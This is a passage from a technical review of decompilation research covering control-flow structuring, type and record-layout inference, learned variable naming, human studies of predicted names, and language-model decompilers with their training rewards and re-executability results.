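| DREAM | 0 | 51,204 | 43,661 | 46.0 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 166,798 | 2,003 | 71.3 |

The last column gives the estimated number of nodes and arrows someone would have to add or remove to turn the decompiled graph into the source's graph. Eliminating gotos adds complexity elsewhere. DREAM's output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source, and rev.ng's has three times as many function calls.

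SAILR prints fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays, yet it comes no closer to the source on the distance measure. This may be partly because distances for large graphs are estimated, since exact ones take too long to compute. For one large function, the estimate was 306 when the true distance was 4. SAILR also makes mistakes, sometimes merging blocks that the compiler never copied.

### From a memory offset to a field

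A decompiler also has to divide registers and memory into variables and give each a type. Machine code refers to memory only by address, so the decompiler has to infer each type from how the program uses the stored value.

*STRIDE* contains a good example, a function that takes an address `a1` and two values. Rewritten so that `load4(p)` reads four bytes at address `p` and `store4(p, v)` writes them, it comes to this:

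```
if load4(a1) >= load4(a1 + 4), return 0
store8(load8(a1 + 8)  + 8 * load4(a1), a2)
store4(load8(a1 + 16) + 4 * load4(a1), a3)
store4(a1, load4(a1) + 1)
return 1
```

Consider offset 8. The program reads eight bytes there, adds a multiple of 8, and writes to the resulting address. The eight bytes must therefore be an address themselves, and the multiples of 8 suggest an array of eight-byte items. Seidel, Thomas and Rieck (2026), in *Practical Type Inference*, give the general form that analysis tools look for:

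$$\text{address} = \text{base} + \text{index} \times \text{element size} + \text{offset}$$

Here the base is the value at offset 8, the index is the value at offset 0, the element size is 8, and the last offset is zero. The same reasoning covers the other fields:

| Offset | Size in bytes | How the function uses it | Likely field | Name in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Position for the next item; goes up by one | Number of items | `size` |
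| 4 | 4 | The function gives up when the count reaches it | Capacity | `max_size` |
| 8 | 8 | Start of an array in steps of 8 | Pointer to eight-byte items | `keys` |
| 16 | 8 | Start of an array in steps of 4 | Pointer to four-byte items | `values` |

So `a1` points to a record with four fields, and `load8(a1 + 8)` becomes something like `a1->field_8`. The function only copies the eight-byte items, so a reader would need another function, perhaps one that compares two of them, to find out that they are text strings in the source.

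Some types cannot be recovered even in principle. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) gives four pairs of different C functions that GCC compiles to identical machine code. In the first pair, one function inverts the bits of an 8-bit number and the other those of a 32-bit number. In the second, one function finds the address of a character in a string and the other adds two integers. The functions in the third pair both store two numbers, one as separate variables and the other as fields of one record. In the last, one function doubles a number by counting up in a loop and the other multiplies it by two. Looking at the functions' callers might distinguish some of these pairs, but one can build the same kind of example for whole programs.

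Bosamiya and colleagues conclude that tools should stop trying to recover the programmer's types. Their tool, TRex, records which operations the code performs on each value and only at the end picks the C type that fits best. It scored higher than Ghidra on 123 of 125 binaries. They designed the scoring themselves to reward the features they think analysts want, which seems reasonable to me because there is no single right answer to score against.

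Other tools do aim for the original types, with very uneven results. XTRIDE, a system by Seidel and colleagues, compares the code around a variable with code whose types are already known. It gets 90 per cent of types right on a standard test set, with 98 per cent for functions that also occur in its training data and 69 per cent for the rest. It can only propose types from its training data, so it can't describe a record invented for one program.

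*LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder task of recovering a record's whole layout correctly. Its system uses a language model to propose a layout, then tests it by running the function. For one eight-byte field, the system couldn't determine from the code whether the value was a number or a pointer to another record, so it ran the function once with each. The function finished when given a pointer, but crashed when given a plain number, as soon as it used that number as an address.

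LOHRE got 58 per cent of layouts right on one set of programs and 36 per cent on Windows system code. Without test runs to check the model's guesses, the figures fell to 19 and 9 per cent. XTRIDE's percentages are much higher, partly because they include all the simple integers.

The tools differ even more in speed. LOHRE takes 401 seconds and costs about three cents per function. According to Seidel and colleagues, an average firmware image, the built-in software that starts a computer, has over 50,000 functions. XTRIDE would process an image that size in about two seconds, while LOHRE would take 232 days of computing and cost about $1,500, although many machines could share the work.

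### A catalogue of faults

Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, identified what goes wrong across these steps by comparing decompiled functions with their source line by line. They counted a difference as a fault if it changed what the code does or if C programmers wouldn't normally write it that way. In 235 pairs of functions, they found more than a thousand faults, not counting wrong names and types, which were too numerous to mark. Their taxonomy has 15 main categories and 52 labels in all.

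They also asked what it would take to repair each kind of fault:

| What a repair needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The output gives a string's address instead of its text |
| The right types, then a fixed rule | Raw address arithmetic instead of a field; a record split into separate variables |
| A rule of thumb | Extra variables; a return value that the original function didn't have |
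| Knowledge of other programs | Names; the meaning of a constant; an oddly written loop |

Few faults fall in the first row, probably because decompilers already apply most of the fixed rules available. Supplying correct types makes seven of the 15 categories easy to fix, wholly or in part, which explains why so much research goes into types.

Rules of thumb work fairly well. One is to remove any variable that the code sets once and reads once. In a large collection of decompiled functions, 86 per cent of such variables had no counterpart in the source. Another is to drop a function's return value if no caller uses it, which would be correct about 76 per cent of the time.

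Faults that change behaviour are harder to repair, because the output no longer contains the information needed to correct it. All four decompilers in the comparison had some of these faults. A later section covers how often raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays output passes tests.

### What a decompiler takes for granted

Most of these methods assume that a familiar compiler produced the binary. SAILR, for example, follows one version of GCC, but its advantage carried over to older and newer versions and to Clang, another widely used compiler. On Coreutils, it printed between 152 and 170 gotos with each of these compilers, against about 450 for Hex-Rays. The advantage nearly disappeared with Microsoft's compiler. On 45 functions from the compression library Zlib, SAILR printed 12 gotos and Hex-Rays 14. The sample is small, but Basque and colleagues suspect that Hex-Rays has special patterns for Windows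 code.

Exact knowledge of the compiler doesn't guarantee readable output either. *DeCompCert* (2026) presents a decompiler with a correctness proof for code from one compiler, CompCert. The evaluated version keeps the gotos and recovers no loops or `switch` statements.

Obfuscation deliberately breaks the assumption. Control-flow flattening, for example, puts all of a function's blocks inside one big loop and uses a variable to select the next block, which hides the original nesting. *Decoupling is a Necessity* (2026) describes a model that predicts the outline of the source from such distorted code. The model learned from examples how source outlines relate to their distorted versions, so it relies on patterns common in programs instead of rules about the compiler.

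The source language matters too. Most decompilers print C whatever language the programmer used, and Dramko and colleagues say it's unclear what a correct C version of a Go program would be, since Go has features that C lacks. Kohli and colleagues found that both conventional and language-model tools do much worse on languages other than C. Analysts of the Duqu malware, discussed in a later section, couldn't at first identify the language one part was written in.

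Type recovery also depends on a consistent memory layout. The table of offsets above is valid because a compiler puts the count at offset 0 in every record of that type. An analyst can therefore combine evidence from a function that uses only the count with evidence from another that uses only the arrays. If the position of the count changed from one record to the next, the evidence from different functions would conflict.

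### Structure in synthesized programs

A typical synthesized program needs very little of this work. DreamCoder's output is text in a language whose rules are public, so the reader doesn't have to sort bytes into code and data or untangle jumps. The synthesized run-length decoder expresses repetition with the word `fold` or `map`, where a binary would have a back-edge.

Types are easy as well. Ordinary type inference, the kind built into many programming languages, doesn't transfer directly to binaries because, as Bosamiya and colleagues note, it assumes a single language. A synthesized program meets that condition. Take the function that repeats a value:

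```
f12 = (λ (a b) (map (λ (c) b) (range a)))
```

`range` accepts only a whole number, so `a` is a whole number. `map` returns a list of whatever its inner function returns, which here is always `b`. So `f12` takes a whole number and a value of any type, and returns a list of values of that type. A program can work this out in a fraction of a second, without training data or guessing.

Java offers some evidence that the form of the code makes this much difference. It compiles to bytecode, which keeps more information than machine code. When Dramko and colleagues checked 25 decompiled Java functions, they found only problems with type conversions and a few mostly subtle errors, which they attributed to decompiler bugs. A synthesized program in its original notation loses even less, because nobody has compiled it.

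A little of the record problem remains, because the type "list of numbers" doesn't show that the first number in each run is a length. A reader has to notice that `f12` receives the first number as its count, much as the analyst noticed that the program used offset 0 as a position. Still, reading synthesized code requires almost none of the work that a decompiler does, so at this step the comparison with reverse engineering a binary makes the code look harder to read than it is.

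Some searches work directly on machine instructions, usually to find faster versions of short routines. For their results, the comparison with compiled code may instead understate the difficulty. Such a search need not produce loops with one entrance, keep one kind of value in each memory location, or follow any compiler's patterns, unless its rules require it. A decompiler could still produce output, because, as Behner and colleagues explain, gotos alone can express any connected piece of a graph that has a single entrance. But SAILR would have no compiler transformations to reverse, and XTRIDE might find no similar code to compare with.

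TRex's approach should hold up better, because it describes what the code does with each value and doesn't depend on a programmer having defined a type. None of these decompiler studies tested code found by search, so it is unknown how much worse the tools would do on it. The difference may hardly matter for a routine of twenty instructions, which a person can trace by hand. A long program found by search would be much harder to read, and a reader could no longer assume that an awkward jump came from a neat loop that somebody wrote.

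## Recovering names: predicting what a person would have called it

The fax decoder's instructions show that `v4` is a running total, but compiling removed the name `filled`, so no analysis can deduce it. Tools that restore names have to predict what a programmer would probably have called a variable used this way.

Predicting the name a person would have chosen often works because programmers repeat themselves. They copy functions between projects, use the same libraries, and call a loop counter `i`. A model trained on enough code with its names intact can learn which names usually go with which kinds of use.

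### Learning from programs whose names are known

DIRE, the system that Lacomis and colleagues presented in 2019, learned from C projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers compiled the projects with debugging information, which gave them 164,632 different binaries. They then prepared each binary automatically:

1. Decompile it with the debugging information, so that the pseudo-code contains the programmer's names.
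2. Strip it and decompile it again, which produces placeholders such as `v4`.
3. Work out which placeholder corresponds to which name.
4. Store the pseudo-code with placeholders as the question and the list of names as the answer.

Step 3 is difficult because debugging information also changes the structure of the output. The fax decoder may have a `for` loop in one version and a `while` loop in the other, so comparing them line by line is unreliable. An earlier method based on rules of thumb matched only 73 per cent of names correctly. Lacomis and colleagues instead identify each variable by the addresses of all the instructions that use it. In the decoder, these include the instruction that adds the running total to the next run's length and the one that calculates where `memset` should write. If `filled` and `v4` have the same set of addresses, they are the same variable.

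DIRE puts names together from pieces, so `n_runs` might consist of `n_` and `runs`. Let $X$ be the pseudo-code and $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the pieces of all the names in a function, in order. The model gives this list of names the probability

$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the pieces before piece $t$. Each choice thus depends on the code and on the names chosen so far.

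Suppose the model is naming `a2`, the number of runs. With invented figures, it gives `n_` a probability of 0.3 as the first piece, `runs` a probability of 0.05 as the next, and 0.9 to the name ending there. The probability of `n_runs` is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.014. If `count` has a probability of 0.2 as the first piece and 0.9 of ending there, its probability as a full name is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. `count` is therefore the more probable name, although `n_` is the more probable first piece.

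Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to raise the probability of the programmers' names across all the stored pairs. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{(X,Y)} \sum_{t} w_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

The weight $w_t$ is normally 1. It falls to 0.1 for variables that the decompiler created, where the correct answer is to keep the placeholder because no programmer ever named them. One example is `v6` in the fax decoder. The programmer wrote `runs[i].length` each time, and the decompiler stored the value in a new variable.

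### What a model might call the decoder's variables

The predictions below are an illustration of what such a model might produce. No system made them.

| Placeholder | Programmer's name | Plausible prediction | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | `runs` | `data` | No |
| `a2` | `n_runs` | `count` | No |
| `a3` | `width` | `size` | No |
| `v3` | `row` | `buffer` | No |
| `v4` | `filled` | `offset` | No |
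| `v5` | `i` | `i` | Yes |
| `v6` | None | `len` | Nothing to compare with |

`buffer` is a fairly safe guess for the name of a variable passed to `memset`. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines a function that uses `memset` to clear a variable called `packet`. The paper's training programs passed `memset` a variable called `buffer` more than 500 times and one called `packet` only 25 times, and an existing naming model predicted `buffer`. The decoder uses `row` in much the same way.

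Only one of the six predicted names in the table is an exact match. The predicted names are all accurate and would make the function easier to read, so this score seems harsh. But the names describe only the function's mechanism. `row` and `width` suggested a picture, whereas `buffer` and `size` would fit almost any program.

DIRE's real results show the same bias toward common names. On functions absent from its training data, it correctly named variables called `len` 60 per cent of the time and variables called `value` 28 per cent. For variables called `bytes_read`, it predicted `bytes_read` 13 per cent of the time and `size` 38 per cent. Names that occur everywhere are the easiest to predict, but a reader learns the least from them about what a particular program is for.

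### Recognising old functions and naming new ones

DIRE reproduced 74.3 per cent of the programmers' names exactly. The researchers used no binary for both training and testing, but different binaries often contain the same library functions. DIRE got 85.5 per cent of names right in functions whose entire body also occurred in the training data, and 35.3 per cent in the others. By these figures, nearly four-fifths of the names in the test came from functions that were also in the training data.

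Lacomis and colleagues defend this mixture as realistic because analysts encounter a lot of familiar library code. That is a fair point about binaries, and a tool that recognises a library function saves analysts work. But the overall score depends heavily on how much of the test consists of copies.

Later systems improved both figures. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* introduced DIRTY, which uses a transformer and predicts a type along with each name. VarBERT, another transformer, first trains on ordinary source code and then on decompiled code. *STRIDE* took the opposite direction and dropped neural networks altogether. The table gives exact matches on the data set made for DIRTY, in per cent:

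| System | All functions | Functions also in the training data | Other functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 57.5 | 75.6 | 31.8 |
| DIRTY | 66.4 | 87.1 | 36.9 |
| VarBERT | Not reported | Not reported | 51.3 |
| STRIDE | 80.9 | 98.8 | 56.2 |

STRIDE predicts names using a lookup table. For each place where a variable occurs, it finds the longest stretch of neighbouring symbols, up to 60 on each side, that also occurs in the training data. It looks up the five names that programmers used most often in that position and scores each one. It then adds up each name's scores across all the places where the variable occurs and picks the name with the highest total. This takes about 8 milliseconds per function on a CPU, while VarBERT takes about 44 milliseconds on a GPU.

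The success of a method as simple as a lookup table is the best evidence here of how repetitive human code is. After numbers and variable names had been standardised, 71 per cent of the variables in the test had a neighbouring stretch of 60 symbols that also occurred in the training data. If a table with no representation of what a function does can match or beat neural networks even on functions outside the training data, the networks may also be largely recognising familiar fragments there.

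The split between seen and unseen functions also leaves some overlap between the two groups, because two functions can differ by a single number and count as different, and a programmer's habits carry over from one function to the next. VarBERT got 54 per cent of names right when other functions from the same binary could appear in its training data, and 45 per cent when they couldn't.

GenNm, a system built by Xu and colleagues, did better on programs from projects that had contributed other programs to the training data than on programs from new projects. On one data set, 42 per cent of the words in its names were right for familiar projects and 31 per cent for new ones. On another, the figures were 45 and 30 per cent. Xu and colleagues had removed near-copies, so that no test function closely resembled a training function. The difference therefore probably comes from each project's naming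 style and subject matter.

### Names that the model has never met

VarBERT chooses from a fixed list of names, a serious limitation because most names are rare. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, more than half of the names occurred only once, and 0.1 per cent occurred over a thousand times. GenNm, a generative model, can compose a new name from common pieces. For example, it can form `ip_hdrlen` from the abbreviations for "internet protocol", "header" and "length".

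After training the model in the ordinary way, the researchers ran it on the same training examples, collected its mistakes, and trained it to prefer the programmer's name to the wrong one it had produced. When the model names a new program, it first names each function's variables separately. It then names them again in rounds, using the names from the functions that call each function and the functions it calls. If the model named a variable `page_width` in a function that calls the fax decoder, it might change the decoder's `a3` to `width` in the next round.

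For variables whose true names never occurred in training, 22.8 per cent of the words in GenNm's predictions were right, which is well above chance, compared with 8.5 per cent for VarBERT. Of these results, this comes closest to measuring how well the models infer names rather than recognise them.

Xu and colleagues compare names word by word because exact matching gives no credit for synonyms. Precision is the share of words in the predicted name that match a word in the programmer's name, and recall is the share of the programmer's words that the prediction matches. Both measures also count near-synonyms from a list as matches. `wait_sec` and `timeout` still score zero against each other, so the researchers also had GPT-4 grade names from 1 to 5. It gave more than half of GenNm's names at least a 4, both for fitting the context and for accuracy.

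In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and Jin (2026) tried to make scores from different studies comparable. They mention a function-naming model that scored 0.715 on its developers' own data and 0.05 in another team's comparison. REBench combines the programs from earlier studies, compiled for four kinds of processor at four levels of optimization. It excludes duplicates and functions of fewer than ten lines, and is designed to keep information from the unstripped version out of the question.

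They trained seven open models, with 13 to 15 billion parameters each, on 160,000 functions and tested them on 40,000 others. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and runs from 0 to 1. Most scores were below 0.1:

| Task | Best F1 among the seven models |
|---|---|
| Function names, 64-bit PC programs | 0.16 |
| Function names, 32-bit PC programs | 0.38 |
| Variable names, 64-bit PC programs, no optimization | 0.21 |
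| Variable names, 64-bit PC programs, optimized | 0.06 |
| Function names, real device firmware | 0.08 |

Optimization makes variable names harder to predict because it merges and rearranges the variables. The DIRE evaluation included no optimized programs, although most released software is optimized. The firmware results also show how much the models depend on familiar text. The best score for variable names was 0.20 on Ghidra's output, which the models had trained on, but 0.04 on Hex-Rays pseudo-code for the same functions.

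The best models of late 2026 would probably beat these scores, but these studies didn't test them. Won and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 to 2025 and left out ChatGPT and every larger commercial model. They also compressed the models to save memory and let them read only about a thousand symbols at a time. Xu and colleagues did test GPT-4, which is far less capable than the best models of late 2026. It reached a precision of 31 per cent after seeing three examples, while GenNm reached 43 per cent on the same functions.

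A good tool currently restores nearly all names in functions from its training data and about half in functions that resemble them. On new projects, with near-copies removed, about three words in ten are right. Small models tested on REBench do even worse.

### Whether predicted names help people

Using any of these scores assumes that a name closer to the original helps the reader more. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in an experiment with 40 people who had reverse engineering experience, of whom 30 were students and nine worked full time. Each person read four decompiled functions of at most 50 lines and answered two questions about each one. For every function, the participant saw either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types, chosen at random.

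DIRTY's names made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. The odds of a correct answer were about 7 per cent lower with them, but if the published margin is a standard error, the data are consistent with anything from 40 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher. Participants with DIRTY's names took 26 seconds longer per question on average, which could also be chance. They still rated the names much more helpful than Hex-Rays's placeholders.

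DIRTY clearly failed on one question, which the average does not show. The question used a function that visits every node of a tree and calls another function at each one. DIRTY gave the function's arguments sensible names but swapped two of them, putting the name for a comparison function on a piece of extra data. Almost everyone who saw the plain version matched the arguments to their roles correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. One of them explained that the names "were very intuitive". Those who answered correctly said they had checked how the code used each argument.

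DIRTY's names seem to have helped with other functions, including one that joins two file paths. This suggests that the help from good names and the harm from bad ones partly cancelled out. Suppose a right name saves a reader one minute and a misleading one wastes two. A tool that always offers a name would then save time overall only if it were right more than two-thirds of the time. The real figures are unknown, and many wrong names, such as `buffer` for `row`, do little harm. Still, an average effect near zero is not surprising at the accuracy these tools reach on new code.

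Yang and colleagues also checked whether names more similar to the originals were associated with better answers, and mostly they weren't. Twelve programmers rated the similarity of the names, and higher ratings were associated with slightly fewer correct answers and longer times. This is weak evidence because there were only four functions, and the names in a difficult function may happen to have been closer to the originals.

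The experiment didn't test how much correct names help, because no group saw the programmers' real names. It measured only the value of DIRTY's guesses. The functions were also short and self-contained, and a careful reader could use their structure to answer the questions, such as what value a variable has at a certain line. Names may matter much more to an analyst who has a thousand functions and wants to know which one to open.

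However, SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress page from a network of security researchers, describes a user study that found VarBERT gave a statistically significant benefit for understanding decompiled functions. VarBERT had reproduced 51 per cent of names on its developers' data, against 38 per cent for DIRTY, so its suggestions may have been accurate enough to help.

Experiments on ordinary source code have had similar results. According to the summary in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026), descriptive names can help programmers find logic errors faster, depending on the task and the programmer's experience. Misleading cues can give programmers a false first impression of what the code does, which is the danger McDermott had in mind when he proposed renaming routines.

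### Language models on code without names

Shen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models. They took working code and changed only the names, so every version did the same thing. One version had near-synonyms, another had placeholders such as `var0`, and the last had names from an unrelated piece of code. If the unrelated code were a password checker, the fax decoder's `row` might become `password`.

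The study tested eight models, from small ones built for code to GPT-4o-mini, on tasks such as summarising or completing a function. The tasks based on an existing collection of functions with descriptions used 600 examples. Performance generally fell as names became less informative, and it was worst when names were misleading. When names were borrowed from another program, models tended to describe that program instead. Instructions in the prompt and extra training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

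In one control, the task was to work out a variable's type, and names had less effect when the nearby code was enough to settle it. This fits the distinction between structure and names. A summary depends more on names because it usually has to state what the code is for.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) scrambled the names of variables and functions in two standard sets of programming problems. As expected, models got worse at summarising the code, but they also got worse at predicting its output, even though every instruction they needed was still there. The suggested reason is memorisation. A model may have seen a well-known problem many times in training, and the names help it recognise the problem. If so, the decline comes partly from failed recognition and partly from real trouble following the code.

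This complicates the disagreement between Wentworth and Xuan. A large drop in performance without names would have favoured Wentworth, and the models do perform much worse without them, even on questions that structure alone can answer. But some of the drop occurs because removing names makes familiar code unfamiliar, which doesn't apply to a synthesized program because it was never familiar.

Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger and more recent model, also had trouble with false names. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), it reconstructed obfuscated code that contained plausible but wrong names, and it kept them in its clean version. The study cites earlier work in which misleading names harmed small code models more than random strings did.

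Plain pseudo-code always has placeholder names. A naming tool replaces them with names that may be meaningful or misleading, and the reader can't tell which without going back to the code. *Decompiling the Synergy*, which a later section covers, studied analysts working with language models and likewise found harmful hallucinations alongside the benefits.

### Scoring a name that has no original

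Researchers can measure all this for binaries because they have the source code. The programmer's name is only one acceptable answer. Won and colleagues cite an experiment in which two developers naming the same function chose the same name 6.9 per cent of the time. But whoever picked the original name knew what the variable was for.

`v6` in the fax decoder has no original name, which is common. In DIRE's data, the typical decompiled function had five variables, of which three had an original name. Lacomis and colleagues discuss a function that returns `x + 5`, where the decompiler puts the result in a new variable. Calling it `sum` would help a reader, but `filename` would mislead them. They had no automatic way to tell helpful names from misleading ones for such variables, so they left these variables out of the score.

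Every function and variable in the synthesized run-length decoder is in the same position as `v6`. A language model could easily label `f31`, and the label might sound as convincing as a correct name for a stripped function. But an accuracy of 50 or 80 per cent on binaries does not directly measure how good labels for invented functions are, because those functions have no original names to compare the labels with.

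Some invented functions have a human-written equivalent that can stand in for the missing original. Programmers have written the equivalent of `f31` many times, usually under the name `flatMap` or `concatMap`. A reader can run both on the same inputs and adopt the human name if the outputs agree. This is recognition again, and it works only when the search has rediscovered a function that people had already named.

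For the rest, a score has to measure what the label does for a reader. The simplest version tests prediction. Show someone the label and the types of the inputs, but not the code, and ask what the function returns for a new input. With the label `repeat_value` and the inputs 3 and 7, a reader should answer 7 7 7. The label's score is the improvement over a meaningless one:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{label}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{serial number})$$

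A misleading label can score below zero, as it should. A language model could serve as the reader, which would make the test easy to run. Its tendency to rely on names would be useful, since a false label would lead it to a wrong prediction. The test needs a limit on label length, or the best label would be a complete retelling of the code.

However, prediction tests only what a name conveys about behaviour. `unpack_fax_row` and `unpack_map_row` would lead to the same predictions, and so would a label that describes the steps but not their purpose. A language model's names for LILO's polygon functions accurately described moving and rotating, and might do well on this test.

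Testing whether the labels help readers choose functions would catch that weakness. One group of readers would get a library of labelled functions and a new task, such as drawing a hexagon, and try to choose the right function. Another group would do the same with the labels shuffled among the functions. If both groups did equally well, the labels didn't help. Grand and colleagues came close to this test when they found that a model solved fewer tasks with numbered functions, though they compared whole libraries rather than individual names.

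A label that passes both tests is worth having, but it can't be checked against a person's intent as a recovered name can. If a tool correctly renames `a3` in the fax decoder to `width`, the person who wrote the code could confirm that this is what they meant. No one meant anything by `f31`, so a label for it can be judged only by whether it is useful.

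## Language-model decompilers: what they rewrite and how often behaviour survives

A language-model decompiler rewrites the whole function. The result is usually much easier to read, but it can misrepresent the program's behaviour. A naming tool changes only the placeholder names in a decompiler's output, so a bad name can mislead a reader but can't change what the code does.

### Two designs

An end-to-end system translates assembly code into C, while a refinement system rewrites the pseudo-code produced by a decompiler such as Ghidra or Hex-Rays. Refinement builds on the loops, variables and types the decompiler has already recovered, but it can also inherit the decompiler's mistakes.

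Both designs have to fill in details that the binary leaves open. The fax decoder's pseudo-code reads the length of a run as `*(unsigned char *)(a1 + 2 * v5)`. The tidy version is `runs[i].length`, which compiles only if the model also declares a record with a field called `length`. If the model declares that field as `char` instead of `unsigned char`, a run of 200 pixels becomes −56 on most PCs, where a `char` holds values from −128 to 127. The run then passes the check for overlong rows, because adding a negative number lowers the total. `memset` reads −56 as an enormous length, and the program crashes. A test fax with no run above 127 would not reveal the problem. This example is invented, but several of the real errors below resemble it.

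### What LLM4Decompile learns from

Tan and colleagues released LLM4Decompile, a family of open models that includes both designs, in 2024. They took C functions from ExeBench, a public collection of code from real projects, and compiled them at four levels of optimization, from none (O0) to aggressive (O3). They then paired each result with its source. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

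where $x$ is the assembly code or pseudo-code and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the symbols of the programmer's source. DIRE's training has nearly the same form, but here $y$ is the whole function rather than a list of names.

The sum measures how closely the model's predictions follow the programmer's text. Suppose the model gives the name `width` a probability of 0.05 and the comparison sign `>` a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the name adds 3.0 to the sum and the sign adds 0.7. The name therefore counts for more in training, though it affects only readability. Writing `>=` in place of `>` would make the decoder reject every row that fits exactly. The objective has no term for this change in behaviour, because training never runs the output.

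Tan and colleagues ran the output afterwards to measure re-executability, the share of functions that compile and pass the supplied tests. The table gives averages over the four optimization levels on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that the team translated from Python into C.

| System | Input | Re-executability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Assembly | 16.0 |
| Ghidra alone | Binary | 20.1 |
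| GPT-4o | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 35.2 |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7 billion parameters | Assembly | 45.4 |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7 billion parameters | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 52.7 |
| LLM4Decompile, 22 billion parameters | Ghidra's pseudo-code | 64.2 |

Optimization makes the task much harder. The smaller refinement model succeeded on 74 per cent of unoptimized functions and 42 per cent of those compiled at O3. When the researchers flattened the control flow, its average fell to 5 per cent, slightly below the 8 per cent for Ghidra alone.

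Ghidra's 20 per cent is a poor measure of how often it gets behaviour wrong. Its pseudo-code contains types such as `undefined4`, which an ordinary C compiler doesn't recognise, and a function that doesn't compile fails every test. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) suspect that many failures occur because people compile a function without declaring the other functions, types and global variables it uses. Their own export tool for Ghidra adds the declarations, and far more of the output then compiles and runs.

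### Structure first, names second

SK2Decompile, a later refinement system from Tan and colleagues, divides the work between two models. The first turns pseudo-code into a "skeleton", which is the source code with labels such as `func1`, `type1`, `field2` and `var3` in place of the programmer's names. Library names such as `malloc` stay. The second model replaces the labels with meaningful names. In symbols,

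$$P(s \mid u) \approx \sum_i P(s \mid i)\,P(i \mid u)$$

where $u$ is the pseudo-code, $i$ a possible skeleton and $s$ the finished source. The approximation assumes that, given a clean skeleton, the naming model would learn almost nothing more from the pseudo-code. This is close to Xuan's division between structural and naming interpretability, used here as an engineering plan.

Both models first train on examples in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a model produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The first model's reward is

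$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the skeleton does not compile} \\ 1 + \dfrac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

where $G$ is the set of labels in the output and $S$ the set in the correct skeleton. The correct skeleton of the fax decoder has ten labels: one function, one type, two fields and six variables. An output that wrongly merges two of the variables has nine of the ten labels and scores 1.9. An output with all ten labels and the wrong comparison sign scores 2.0, the maximum.

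The naming model's reward compares the finished code with the source. Another model turns each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the reward is the similarity of the two lists. A near-synonym of the programmer's name can therefore score almost as well as the name itself. Neither reward requires running the code. Tan and colleagues considered unit tests but thought that writing them for real programs and recreating the programs' environments would often take too much work.

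SK2Decompile reached 69 per cent re-executability on HumanEval and 60 per cent on MBPP, a larger set of simple programming problems. LLM4Decompile reached 42 and 43 per cent in the same comparison. Part of the gain came from splitting the work between two models. On HumanEval, a single model trained on the same data reached 55 per cent, and the pair reached 64. The rewards added the remaining five points. Since the first reward mainly checks whether code compiles, those five points may come largely from functions that were nearly right but previously failed to compile.

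### Compile, run and repair

Several systems from 2026 compile and run their output, then use the errors to improve it. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make up to three attempts at each function. After a failed attempt, the model receives the compiler's error messages, a crash report, or the tests the code failed.

In one of their examples, the original function fills an array that starts at $n$ and goes up in twos, so an input of 3 should give 3, 5, 7. The model's first attempt calculated the later items as `(i + 1) * 2 + size` and returned 3, 7, 9. The code was readable and compiled. Given the failed test, the model corrected the formula to `i * 2 + a1`.

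Each attempt earns a reward with four weighted parts:

| Part | Weight | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid C | 0.5 | 1 if the output looks like a complete C function, −1 if not | Whether it compiles or works |
| Execution | 1.0 | −1 if it fails to compile, −0.6 if it crashes or runs too long, −0.3 for wrong output, 1 if it passes every test | Inputs that the tests don't include |
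| Syntax | 0.3 | Share of the source's statements and expressions that reappear | Whether different-looking code does the same thing |
| Data flow | 0.2 | Share of the source's dependencies between variables that reappear | The exact calculation |

The first two parts give the faulty array function 0.2 and the corrected one 1.5. The data-flow part barely distinguishes them, because both formulas calculate each item from the same two variables. Training also deducts points when a revision is worse than an earlier version in the same sequence of attempts.

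Unlike the objectives of LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile, this reward depends directly on behaviour. For the 6.7-billion-parameter refinement model, reinforcement learning raised re-executability from 73 to 94 per cent on HumanEval, but only from 62 to 65 per cent on MBPP. The model had three attempts both before and after this training, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. The model also does worse with unfamiliar tools. Its HumanEval score fell from 94 to 65 per cent when Clang compiled the programs instead of GCC, and to 51 per cent when the pseudo-code came from Ghidra instead of Hex-Rays.

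General-purpose models can work in a repair loop too, though later rounds help less. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) allowed language models 50 rounds to turn decompiler output into a program that compiles and links. Across 9,066 repair attempts, each model's success rate rose by about 20 percentage points in the first five to ten rounds, but after round 30, five more rounds added less than two points. A loop can also repair whole programs. *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 91 of 104 Coreutils programs recompiled and passed their tests, and describes this as limited evidence of a successful repair, not proof that the programs are equivalent.

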